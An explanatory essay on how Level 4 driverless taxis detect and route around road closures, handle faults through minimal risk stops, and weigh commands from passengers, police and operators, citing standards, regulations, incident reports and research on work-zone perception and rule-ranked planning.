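# Road closures, vehicle faults and passenger demands: when an automated vehicle should go around, stop or refuse

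## What the vehicle does on its own and who can give it orders

Driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and several other American cities. Software handles all the steering, braking and monitoring of the road, and nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. On most trips, the hardest decision is when to change lanes. Most harder decisions involve road closures, vehicle faults or passenger demands.

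A highway crew closes an on-ramp at 9 p.m. An automated vehicle's map still shows the ramp as open, and its planned route uses it. The vehicle comes around the corner and reaches a row of cones.

A vehicle is in moving traffic with a passenger in the back seat when it detects that one of its brakes is dragging or that a sensor has stopped returning usable data.

A passenger is late for a flight, and her vehicle has stopped short of something in the road. The way ahead looks clear to her, and she tells the vehicle to go on.

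The closed-ramp example resembles a real incident from April 2024. A vehicle belonging to Waymo, the Alphabet-owned taxi company, was returning to its San Francisco depot at night when it reached a closed Highway 101 on-ramp and pulled over in a coned-off area. Other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it in, and six Waymos got stuck. *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (The San Francisco Standard, 2024) reports the company's explanation that the vehicle could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, which Waymo then used in the Bay Area only with a human driver. Roadside staff went out, and the lanes were clear within 30 minutes.

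A vehicle can mistakenly enter a closed road or lane (a missed closure), or stop or turn back where it could safely and lawfully have gone on (a false stop). Missed closures have had the larger consequences so far. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that they were among the incidents that led California to bar Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways in November 2026.

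### Why a driverless vehicle cannot hand the decision back

The field takes much of its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard usually called J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important difference between levels here is whether the design relies on a human to step in.

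At Level 2, the system steers and manages speed while a human driver watches the road and corrects the system when needed. The driver therefore has to handle all three situations, including seeing the cones at a closure and feeling the car pull to one side when it has a fault. The demand to hurry may also come from the driver. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. In one of J3016's examples, which is similar to the closed ramp, emergency crews are directing traffic off the road at an exit after a serious crash, so the system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, and that person drives.

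At Level 4 the design cannot count on any such person. Everyone aboard is a passenger, even someone sitting behind a steering wheel, and the standard defines a passenger as a user with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". A Level 4 design therefore has to contain its own answer to cones, faults and impatient passengers, even if that answer is to stop and call someone. (Level 5 is the same arrangement without limits on where or when the system can drive.)

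The levels describe what the manufacturer intends the system to do, not how well it does it, so a Level 4 taxi that handles roadworks badly is still Level 4. They do have legal weight, though. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state motor vehicle department's rules for commercial service, adopts the SAE definitions and counts Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous.

### Faults, limits and the stopped state

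The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task for a sustained period. That task includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or when to travel, which matters when passengers give orders.

Every Level 4 ADS has an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers built it. These domains can be narrow. SAE International gives the example of a system meant only for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on well-maintained roads with no roadworks. Roadworks alone would put that system outside its domain. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves in areas outside the declared domain.

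When a fault prevents the ADS from driving reliably, or the vehicle is about to leave its domain, the ADS must perform the fallback. At Level 4, this means bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to this state is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

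J3016 describes a brake fault much like the one above. A malfunctioning caliper pulls a Level 4 vehicle to the left whenever it brakes. The ADS detects the deviation, corrects the vehicle's position, and switches to limp-home mode, a form of degraded mode in which the vehicle keeps driving under tighter limits, such as lower speed. It stays in that mode until it reaches a stopped state. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, stop in its current lane, or return to the depot. If the fault disables the ADS itself, for instance because main and backup power both fail, a separate vehicle function may brake to a controlled stop wherever the vehicle is. The standard calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from the minimal risk condition, because no working system remains to choose a better place to stop.

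The word "minimal" is rather strong. J3016 itself allows for a strategy that weighs the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place, so the stopped state results from a judgement that could be wrong. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The terminology may be changing, as a draft amendment to a related UN text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the clumsier but probably more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

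Sources also differ on what triggers the fallback. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which stopping caused trouble, describes the minimal risk condition as the response "whenever uncertainty arises". The triggers in J3016 are narrower: a fault, the edge of the design domain, or a user's request. A vehicle facing a row of cones may have no fault and be well inside its domain, but the scene is ambiguous, and the standard leaves the ADS to determine whether changed conditions call for fallback.

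Remote assistance exists partly for such situations. A person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice, such as a new path around unannounced roadworks, while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time and has authority to overrule the ADS.

### Who may instruct the vehicle

Nobody inside a Level 4 vehicle drives it, but quite a few people can tell it what to do, and they know different things.

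The most ordinary instructions come from signs, cones and barriers. Together with flaggers and traffic officers, they make up temporary traffic control, which changes a road's normal rules for a time. A cone is at the site itself and is often more recent than the map. But it doesn't show why it was put there, and one that a crew forgot to collect looks the same as one that guards an open trench.

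Orders from police officers and road workers take precedence over signs and signals. As Tandon and colleagues point out, an officer may overrule a traffic light, stop vehicles in the middle of an intersection, or wave them through a lane they would not normally use. The officer also knows what is about to happen, such as an ambulance arriving in half a minute, which a map or cone cannot show. However, the officer usually cannot know the state of the vehicle's sensors or the limits of its design domain. Under J3016, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer has only created a condition for the ADS to sense. The announcement is legally a command, but the ADS must detect and interpret it correctly, as it must any other part of the scene.

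The road authority knows about planned work across a whole network, often days ahead. During an emergency, local officials know which blocks they need empty. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let these officials send a manufacturer a geofencing directive, an electronic order for its fleet to leave a defined area and stay out. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. Because the order goes to the company and covers a whole zone, it does little to help a vehicle work out which of two lanes beside a paving machine is open.

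The operating company can see the vehicle's fault reports and knows where else its fleet is having trouble. During the 2024 ramp closure, Waymo rerouted its other vehicles. Its remote staff can look through the vehicle's cameras but can't see anything outside their view. The company also has a say over the trip. Under J3016, the "user" decides whether, when and where to go, and in a taxi fleet the user is whoever dispatches the vehicles.

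The passenger knows things nobody else in the chain can, such as that she has chest pains, that the man at the window is threatening her, or that this is the wrong entrance to the hospital. Tandon and colleagues mention a vehicle that finds a wheelchair-accessible kerb but fails to recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. A passenger who uses a wheelchair would notice at once. But a passenger cannot read the fault log, and from the back seat she may have a poor view of the road beyond the truck in front. She also has a stake in arriving that the road crew does not share.

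These instructions can conflict with the vehicle's design as well as with each other. In discussing heavy trucks, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) anticipates that police or the state road authority will sometimes divert a vehicle onto a route outside its design domain, and that the vehicle may then have to go to a minimal risk condition. A truck could therefore respond to an officer's lawful order by stopping instead of taking the diversion.

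One solution is an override, a command that makes the vehicle act against its own decision, and California specifies who can use one. A 2024 statute, AB 1777, provides for a remote human operator to immobilise the vehicle and for emergency officials to move it or cause it to move, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The April 2026 rules add access to manual override systems for first responders. Passengers get less control under the state's 2018 rules, which require a two-way communication link with the remote operator.

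### "Go" and "stop"

Passengers give two kinds of command, and most of the argument depends on the difference between them. They use "go" to ask the vehicle to set off or continue when it would otherwise wait, and "stop" to ask it to end the movement, usually so that they can get out.

Under J3016, a passenger can make the vehicle stop, but the ADS determines where. A Level 4 ADS is supposed to perform the fallback when a user requests a minimal risk condition, just as it would after a fault. A vehicle with no driver controls may have an emergency stop lever. Pulling it leads to a minimal risk condition if there is a shoulder to use, or to a stop in the vehicle's path if there isn't.

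The standard gives the passenger no equivalent way to make the vehicle go. In a vehicle that also has a steering wheel and pedals, the passenger may ask to take over the driving, and the ADS may delay the handover until it is safe, for instance after a tight curve. Taking over makes the passenger a driver, but it does not oblige the ADS to drive somewhere it has judged unsafe.

A passenger's mistaken "stop" usually just spoils the trip and perhaps blocks a lane, while a mistaken "go" may send the vehicle into a work crew who never agreed to the risk. That is a decent reason to treat the two commands differently, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Stopping can be the dangerous choice in a fast lane or on a railway crossing, and California now requires companies to report whether an immobilised vehicle was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle. A passenger may also say "go" to escape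 danger, such as someone pulling at the door handle.

Some commands to continue are also less about driving than they sound. "Take me to the other terminal" changes the destination, which is outside the driving task, while "Drive round those cones" asks for a manoeuvre, which the ADS is responsible for. The passenger late for her flight probably thinks she is choosing where to go, but she has asked for a manoeuvre.

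A passenger may also want the vehicle to stop when it keeps moving. In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée in a Waymo on a Bay Area freeway that was closed for construction. By his account, the vehicle went through cones and sped up among construction trucks with police behind it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) quotes him as saying he "felt utterly helpless". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the vehicle eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's description, supported by some video. A power to refuse passengers would not have helped Slade, but a dependable stop command might have. However, stopping abruptly among moving trucks carries its own risks.

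### Four answers and where they part

Four views compete over who or what should decide in such cases.

- A vehicle that is faulty or in doubt should stop, or not set off at all, because a stationary vehicle is less likely to hurt anyone.
- The passenger should decide, since it is her trip and she may have reasons that no sensor can pick up.
- The vehicle should be able to make a safety refusal, declining a request whose result it judges unsafe or unlawful, because people outside would share the danger.
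- Hard decisions should go to a remote person, who can interpret an odd scene better than software and has no flight to catch.

They differ on three points. The first is whether the vehicle can tell that a road is closed, since a refusal based on a misread scene protects nobody. The second is whether a stopped vehicle is safer than a moving one, given the traffic behind it and any ambulance trying to get past. The third is whether the passenger or the vehicle tends to be right when they disagree, which may well depend on whether the passenger wants it to go or stop.

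## How a vehicle learns that a road is closed and plans around it

An automated vehicle can detect a road closure with its own sensors or receive a message from somebody who already knows about it. There are good arguments for both approaches.

The argument for having a vehicle detect closures with its own sensors is that they observe the closure itself, while every other source only reports it. Crews move cones as work advances, and some closures, such as those for burst water mains, are unplanned. Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* that temporary speed limits are often missing from digital maps and that site conditions may change faster than map updates can spread. A vehicle that can read cones and signs doesn't depend on thousands of road agencies and contractors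 to file good data on time. It needs this ability anyway, because drivers must obey roadside signs even when a database doesn't match them.

Closure data can warn a vehicle earlier than its camera can. The camera picks up a closed ramp only when the vehicle is nearly at it, and by then the vehicle has passed easier alternatives, such as an earlier exit. The road authority may have known about the closure for weeks. A record stating that the ramp is closed from 9 p.m. also needs much less interpretation than a picture of cones in the dark, and it isn't affected by fog.

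Planted signs or false data can mislead a vehicle by either route.

### Finding the cones and reading the signs

To recognize a closure from what is on the road, the vehicle has to detect the relevant objects, read any text, and work out which objects belong together and what area they close off. It then compares the result with its map, removes the closed area from the space where it may drive, and looks for another way. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

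Much of the public evidence on detection comes from one collection of images, *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024). It has 7,416 pictures from 18 American cities, covering more than 5,000 work zones, with labels for 15 kinds of object, from cones and drums to arrow boards and police officers. The team first tried two general-purpose detectors, which are supposed to find any object that a user can name. These scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false or badly placed detections. A conventional detector that the team trained on its own images scored about 30.

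The measure penalizes predicted outlines that fit loosely, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that the detector misses 70% of cones. But one version of the trained detector scored 43.8 on objects that looked large in the picture and 16 on those that looked small. This is worrying for a vehicle that needs early warning, because distant cones look small.

Barriers, panels and work vehicles vary from city to city, and a detector trained in one city does worse elsewhere. Existing methods for adapting it to new places left large gaps, such as 20.7 points for vertical panels (on a more lenient version of the score), but labelled images from additional cities helped. A company opening service in a new city should therefore probably expect to collect images of roadworks there.

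Signs are harder to recognize than cones because they come in so many versions. Ghosh and colleagues found 360 different wordings and 62 different pictograms on 8,242 temporary signs. An off-the-shelf text reader got 56% of the words right overall, but only 13.2% on signs that took up less than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and enlarging the small signs before reading them raised that figure to 34.5%. Dirt, vandalism and partly hidden lettering caused errors even close up, and in one case the software read "Keep Right" as "Keep Bight".

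The lamps on electronic message boards flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera that scans the scene line by line can catch some of them while they are off. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues came across seven of these boards in their test drives. Their camera captured three clearly, and the software read the speed limit correctly on all three. It could not reliably read the other four, which came out blurred or incomplete.

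### What the words change

Suppose that the software has read the word "closed". What the vehicle should do still depends on the other words on the sign.

A "Road closed" sign on a barrier across the carriageway applies to practically everyone except the crew and anyone they let in. The vehicle should find a route that avoids that stretch.

Where a sign says "Road closed to through traffic", drivers can usually still enter to reach an address along the closed stretch, at least as far as the works. The right behaviour therefore depends on the vehicle's destination, which its cameras can't detect. A vehicle that treats the sign as a full closure will refuse to take a passenger home to her own street, while one that ignores the sign on a trip across town will be blocked by the works.

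A "Ramp closed" message applies only to the ramp, and the main road stays open. A vehicle planning to leave the freeway there should stay in its lane and take a later exit. If the software applies the closure to the lane straight ahead, the vehicle may brake in fast traffic on an open road. A vehicle on a city street heading for a closed on-ramp should stay on the streets or find another entrance, if its design domain allows it.

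The software must link each sign to a particular piece of road and a particular set of users. Ghosh and colleagues found temporary signs meant only for pedestrians or delivery vehicles, and others that make sense only together with a neighbouring sign. One sign in their collection concerns a Burger King and is relevant almost only to vehicles going there.

An instruction can also change while the vehicle has it in view. In one of the team's video sequences, a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, a truck passes, and the worker turns the sign to "SLOW". Software that used only the first frame would keep the vehicle waiting indefinitely.

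### Grouping cones into a closure

A cone doesn't by itself mean that a road is closed, because it may be standing in a car park or on the back of a truck. To find more work-zone pictures in other image collections, Ghosh and colleagues selected pictures with at least three work-zone objects, of at least two kinds, filling at least a tenth of the picture. With this rule, their trained detector found 411 pictures in a large driving dataset, 84.9% of which showed work zones. A general-purpose detector found 32, about half of which showed work zones. The rule works well enough for collecting pictures, but it would be a poor way for a moving vehicle to detect closures, because a sign and a row of cones across a distant ramp fill far less than a tenth of the view.

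The vehicle also needs to know the shape of the closed area. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common method goes wrong. The method draws the outline that a rubber band would form if stretched around a group of cones. If cones line both sides of an open lane and the software groups them all together, the outline covers the lane. The software then reports a blocked road, even though it has located every cone correctly, and the vehicle stops unnecessarily.

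Grouping too little causes the opposite error. If each cone counts as a separate obstacle, the gaps between them look like places to drive. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Waymo's recall of June 2026, which documents vehicles entering closures after driving past closure signs or between cones.

Sahu and colleagues use a neural network that predicts the lane edges, the work-zone edges and one or more driveable paths together, directly from the camera image and without explicit grouping. Input from lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) is optional. They built a dataset of 149,478 simulated and 5,178 real samples to train and test the network. They counted a predicted line as correct if it lay on average within half a metre of the true one, and combined precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. In simulated towns used in training, the camera version scored 0.715 on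 work-zone edges and 0.967 on paths. In unfamiliar towns, the scores fell to 0.174 and 0.400, and adding lidar made almost no difference.

That steep drop matters because every site is new in this task. When the network drove a simulated car over 211 routes, it got a driving score of 64.4 with lidar and 63.0 without, compared with 59.3 for the best rival system. It had 47 collisions with lidar and 45 without, compared with the rival's 71. But all three systems succeeded on about a third of the routes, and the rival had the highest success rate, at 37.4%.

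### From a picture to an alarm

Detections from single images are noisy. A detector may be confident about a work zone in one frame, lose it in the next when a bus passes, and then find it again. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues built a system in 2026 that uses software to make detection steadier.

In each frame, a detector looks for four groups of cues, such as signs, cones, construction vehicles and workers. The software averages the highest confidence from each group. If the average exceeds 0.45, another model scores how well the whole image matches the phrase "active construction site", and the software blends the two scores, giving the object score 60% of the weight. It then smooths the blended score over time, giving each new frame a weight of 0.3 and the running value a weight of 0.7. The vehicle enters a work-zone state when the smoothed score reaches 0.70 and leaves it when the score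 drops to 0.45. This gap keeps the state from flipping back and forth when something briefly hides the cones.

The team tested the system on 490 video sequences from ROADWork. It detected 96.5% of the real work-zone passages (recall), and 68.7% of the passages it announced were real (precision). The scoring was lenient, since any overlap in time between an announced passage and a real one counted as a hit.

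A precision of 68.7% means that about 31 of every 100 alarms were false. If a vehicle stopped at every alarm, more than 31 of every 100 stops would be unnecessary, because the system detects whether the vehicle is inside a work zone, not whether the road is closed, and many work zones leave a lane open. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary driving, which contains far fewer work zones than videos from a work-zone dataset.

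The team designed the system to pass on a work-zone state and a speed limit, not to stop the vehicle. In separate tests it produced 2.6 and 4.2 false alarms an hour, or 26 and 42 in a ten-hour taxi shift. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the vehicle slow down and look more carefully, since slowing down unnecessarily does little harm. But a taxi that stopped that often would be useless and probably a hazard to the traffic behind it.

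The timing results are weaker. The system's estimate of when the vehicle entered the work zone was off by 4.7 seconds on average, early or late. At 65 miles an hour, a vehicle covers about 140 metres in that time. The system was also much less accurate on the approach, when the vehicle could still choose another road, than in the middle of the zone.

Nearly all the ROADWork pictures show daylight and good weather, but crews often close freeway ramps at night. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 kilometres of motorway driving by day and night, recorded with six cameras and lidar, and includes more than 12,000 labelled frames. It also includes simulated work zones built from six basic layouts, such as a single-lane closure and a lane shift, with signs and markings that match six regional standards. In some simulated approaches, a vehicle directly in front hides the signs.

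When the detectors were trained only on real recordings, those using lidar performed best at night, as expected, since lidar supplies its own light. Adding simulated scenes improved every type of detector, camera-based ones the most, but real recordings mattered more. All the real driving took place in one construction corridor 6 to 7 kilometres long, so the results can't show how well the detectors would work at another site.

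### Finding a way through, or round

Once the vehicle has an outline of the closed area, it compares this with the map. If the map shows an open ramp but the cameras show cones across it, the software should usually treat the map as out of date. The vehicle then marks the coned-off lanes as undriveable for the planner that steers it over the next few seconds, and removes the corresponding link from the road network for the planner that chooses its route.

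The route planner searches again without the closed road. This is routine computing unless every remaining route leaves the design domain, as happened to the Waymo at the Highway 101 ramp in 2024. The planner then finds no route, and the vehicle can only stop or ask a remote person.

If the road is only partly closed, the vehicle needs a path through the works. Liu and colleagues designed SAGE for this, and their results suggest that most of the difficulty lies in choosing between paths. SAGE generates 120 candidate paths from the geometry of the scene. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, identifies which side the hazard is on and sketches a path. SAGE uses that sketch only to help rank the candidates, because the sketched path can end up on the side the model identified as dangerous. A final check tests the selected path against rules that the team derived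 from the American manual on traffic signs and road markings. If the path crosses a line of cones, for example, the check looks for a similar path that doesn't.

In tests of SAGE on 2,306 real episodes, at least one candidate path lay within 10 pixels of the human driver's path 87% of the time, so a good path was usually available. Without the language model, poor selection among the candidates accounted for 53% of the error. The full system cut serious violations, such as entering the work area or hitting a cone, from 2.73% of paths to 1.73%.

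On 137 frames that the team classed as safety-critical, violations fell from 34.3% to 24.1%, but the system still chose a seriously wrong path in about a quarter of those frames.

The language model's advice may also arrive late. The geometric part produces its candidates in about a quarter of a second, while the language model takes about 0.7 seconds to describe the scene and 3 seconds to finish. A vehicle at 65 miles an hour travels nearly 90 metres in 3 seconds. SAGE can use the geometric choice in the meantime, so the vehicle always has a path.

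SAGE is also designed to return a path every time, so it cannot report that none exists. If a path breaks the rules and no acceptable replacement exists, it keeps the original and records the violation. That works for a lane shift, but when a road is fully closed, some other part of the vehicle has to detect that no path is acceptable.

### A closure as a cost or as a rule

Whether a lane is closed will often be uncertain, but the vehicle's planner still has to choose a manoeuvre. A weighted planner assigns a penalty to each undesirable feature of a possible manoeuvre, adds up the penalties, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. It treats a possible closure as another penalty, scaled by how likely the closure is.

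In an invented example, a vehicle estimates a probability of 0.6 that its lane is closed, and its designers have set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 100. The expected penalty for carrying on is 0.6 × 100 = 60. The expected penalty is 65 for braking to a stop, because of the traffic behind, and 70 for moving into the open lane, because of a hazard there. The weighted planner chooses the lowest expected penalty, so the vehicle carries on into a lane that it estimates is more likely closed than open.

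No component has failed, and each of the numbers might look reasonable in a design review. With a penalty of 109 instead of 100, the expected penalty for carrying on would have been 65.4 and the vehicle would have braked. The designers could choose a much larger penalty to be safe, but at 1,000 the vehicle would brake for any lane with more than a 6.5% chance of being closed, causing false stops throughout the town.

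Alternatively, a rule can exclude any lane that is more likely to be closed than open, regardless of what the vehicle would save elsewhere by using it. That leaves braking at 65 and the open lane at 70, so the vehicle brakes.

Under a flat exclusion, the vehicle drives in at a closure probability of 0.49 and brakes at 0.51, although the evidence has hardly changed. The rule also doesn't account for how bad the other options are. If a truck is too close behind for the vehicle to brake safely and there is a person in the open lane, the rule still forbids entering an empty coned-off lane, even though that may be the best choice.

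Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) offer a way around this problem in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if x complies fully and grows with the violation. A speed-limit rule, for example, can measure how long the car exceeds the limit. A rulebook ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less.

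When the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down only to break ties. It can use weighted sums only among rules of equal rank.

The framework has no forbidden outcomes, because sometimes every option is bad and the vehicle must still choose the least bad one. Suppose the top rule concerns harm to people, the next counts metres driven inside a closure, and a weighted sum of everything else comes last. In the invented example, if the lane really is closed and nobody would be hurt either way, the closure rule eliminates that lane, and braking wins by 65 to 70. With the truck behind and the person in the open lane, the vehicle takes the coned-off lane because the harm rule comes first, and it drives there for as short a distance as it can.

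The order of the rules affects what the car does. In one example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle is in the car's lane and the top rule is "don't get blocked". The car goes around the obstacle in either case, staying in lane and passing close to it if lane-keeping ranks above clearance, or crossing the lane line if clearance ranks higher. Going around is sensible for a parked van but wrong for the barrier at the entrance to a closed road, where only a closure rule above the blockage rule would prevent it. However, the method guarantees that earlier preferences survive a new rule only if designers add it at the bottom. Adding a closure rule near the top can therefore change what the car does in situations the designers had already settled.

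Ranked rules also don't settle what a vehicle should do when it is unsure whether a lane is closed. Censi and colleagues define the rules over outcomes, in which the vehicle either enters a closed lane or doesn't. If designers use the expected violation instead, even a 1% chance of closure outweighs every lower-ranked rule, and the vehicle brakes for every stray cone. To avoid that, somebody has to choose a threshold, just as somebody had to choose the penalty of 100, and how well the threshold works depends on how good the closure estimate is. Ranking does ensure that many small conveniences can't add up to a reason for driving among road workers, which seems worth having.

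### Being told

The Work Zone Data Exchange is a common American format for publishing roadworks as data, so that a fleet operator doesn't have to write new software for every state's website. Each entry covers a stretch of road and gives its location, direction, start and end times, and effect on traffic. Liu and colleagues note that it can also give a status for each lane, such as "closed" or "shift-left". Road authorities publish these entries in feeds that a company's computers can check every few minutes. The closed ramp would be one record with a location, a status of "closed" and a start time of 9 p.m., and the route planner could plan a route around it before the vehicle left the depot.

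How much a feed covers depends on who reports to it. Planned work on a major highway will probably appear, but a utility crew digging up a side street may never report it. Planned work can be listed before the road closes. If the crew starts an hour early, though, the feed is wrong until somebody updates it, and the update may be late because the people best placed to make it are busy closing the road. Vehicles make needless detours if a closure stays in the feed after the road reopens. When a closure is missing from the feed, a vehicle that uses the feed is no better off than one without it.

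Even a perfect entry gives the vehicle only part of the information it needs. Liu and colleagues observe that an instruction such as "shift left" doesn't specify where the shift begins, how far it goes or what shape it takes. The vehicle still has to find its path between the cones.

When one vehicle finds a closure, the company can also send the location to the rest of its fleet, as Waymo did in 2024 when it rerouted other vehicles away from the 101 ramp. This works for unplanned closures and needs no help from any agency. However, it covers only roads where the fleet already drives, and at least one vehicle has to reach the closure without warning.

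Sharing closure reports also spreads mistakes, and the whole fleet may detour because one vehicle wrongly reported a closure. The company could wait for a second vehicle to confirm the report, but that sends the vehicle to what may be a real closure. Reopenings are also hard to detect, because a fleet that avoids a ramp has no vehicle there to see the crew remove the cones. The company needs to set an expiry time for the closure, use an outside source, or send a vehicle to check.

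California's geofencing directives are for emergencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the state legislature created them in AB 1777, and the DMV incorporated that law into its April 2026 rules, whose emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, lets dispatchers, police officers and first responders send a directive by commonly available means and identify the place by something as simple as a street address. It defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action. That plainly covers a gas leak but doesn't easily fit a paving job that a city scheduled weeks ahead. The DMV's own rules may be broader.

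The company's two-minute limit runs from when it receives the message to when it issues its own direction, according to the statutory text on FindLaw. The limit does not include the time the vehicles then need to drive out. At 25 miles an hour a vehicle covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one a few streets from a fire could reach it before its instructions arrive, even if the company meets the deadline.

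Officials can issue a directive for any street where they see a need, but at a fire they may be too busy to send one in the first few minutes. Errors are likely to come from zones that are too large, because a rough boundary around an address also takes in open streets. The company still has good reason to comply, because violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A vehicle that stops inside the zone has not done what the official asked.

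### When the data and the road disagree

A feed is useful even to a vehicle that detects closures well, because it changes how strongly the sight of cones should count as evidence of a closure. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of ramps are closed on a given night, and that the vehicle's cameras report a closure at 95% of closed ramps and 5% of open ones.

Without a feed of road closures, the vehicle has to rely on its cameras to detect them. If 100 out of 10,000 ramps are closed, and the cameras flag 95 of those but also 495 of the 9,900 open ones, then the chance that a flagged ramp is closed is 95 out of 590, or about 16%. A planner that excludes only lanes more likely to be closed than open would still use the ramp.

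Now suppose that the feed lists this ramp as closed tonight, and that such listings are right 80% of the time. The same sighting raises the chance of closure to almost 99%. Neither source could have given that confidence by itself. (The calculation assumes that the feed and the cameras make their mistakes independently, which is roughly plausible, since fog on a lens doesn't alter a database.)

If the feed lists the ramp as closed but the cameras detect no closure, the chance that it is closed is still about 17%. The crew may have packed up early, or the cameras may have missed the cones. Taking another route adds a few minutes, while entering a closed ramp could put the vehicle among workers, so the vehicle should probably avoid the ramp if it has another route.

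If the feed shows a road as open but there are cones across it, the vehicle should treat the road as closed. A missing entry is weak evidence that a road is open, because many closures never reach a feed. A reasonable design would let data remove a road from the vehicle's route but never let it authorise driving past a barrier. The drawback is that the vehicle will also avoid roads that have reopened but are still listed as closed or still have cones across them, and it will stop where there is no other route.

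## The case for stopping: faults, doubt and the refusal to set off

A vehicle with no open route has to stop. Under the broader case for stopping, a vehicle that is faulty or unsure of its surroundings should also stop, even when it could probably drive on, and it shouldn't set off if the problem appears before departure. Tandon and colleagues describe this as the framework that automated vehicles follow today, though they think current designs rely too heavily on stopping.

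### The argument for standing still

The simplest argument for stopping is that a vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A two-tonne car has about 840 kilojoules at 65 miles an hour, 125 at 25 miles an hour, and none at a standstill. A parked vehicle won't run anyone over, even if it misreads the scene around it. According to Tandon and colleagues, the minimal risk condition rests on the assumption that less motion means less risk. Their examples are a mechanical failure and bad weather that degrades the sensors. On this logic, the vehicle should stop as soon as it can and wait until the problem is over. But this argument leaves out the energy of other vehicles, such as a truck coming up behind.

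A damaged vehicle is also poor at assessing its own damage, because the computer that estimates how well it can still detect its surroundings relies on sensors that may have failed. If mud covers part of a lidar window, the sensor may return fewer points in that direction, which can look a lot like empty road. An estimate that the vehicle is fit to drive may well be right, but it depends on the sensors whose condition is in doubt.

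That is a good reason for caution, but damage that makes the vehicle unreliable at deciding whether to drive on also makes it unreliable at deciding where to pull over. If the worry is serious, the vehicle needs a second system, with its own sensors and power, that can carry out the stop.

A passenger who wants to carry on with a soft tyre has accepted some risk to herself, but the cyclist in the next lane hasn't, and nobody can ask him. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires that when a collision threatens, the ADS must not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. The clause is about emergency braking and swerving, but the same principle seems to apply to a faulty brake.

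It is less clear how much risk the cyclist has accepted. The same regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service, and human drivers often travel with soft tyres. By that measure, a minor fault need not end a trip. Many people want a stricter measure, however. Consumer Reports (2026) cites its own survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 68% said that safety standards for automated vehicles should be stricter than those for ordinary cars and 3% said they should be less strict.

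### How a vehicle discovers a fault

Under EU law, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure occurs when a component stops working as its designers intended. By analogy, a nail in a tyre is a fault while the tyre still holds enough air for the vehicle to steer and brake, and good fault handling responds before the tyre fails.

The regulation requires the ADS to diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. Some faults are easy to diagnose and others are hard, as four ordinary examples show.

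Low tyre pressure is about the easiest fault to detect. A sensor in the wheel measures it, and the software compares the reading with a limit. An open door is nearly as simple, since a switch in the latch detects whether the door has closed, although a worn switch may signal that a closed door is open.

Cars normally have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. The vehicle can detect the loss of a circuit from a falling fluid level or from pressure that doesn't rise when it brakes. But a slow leak may not show until the vehicle needs to brake hard.

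The blocked lidar is the hardest of these to handle, because the software has to detect that something is missing. It can compare the lidar data with the camera images. If the cameras show a parked van where the lidar has no points, one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but radar data may.

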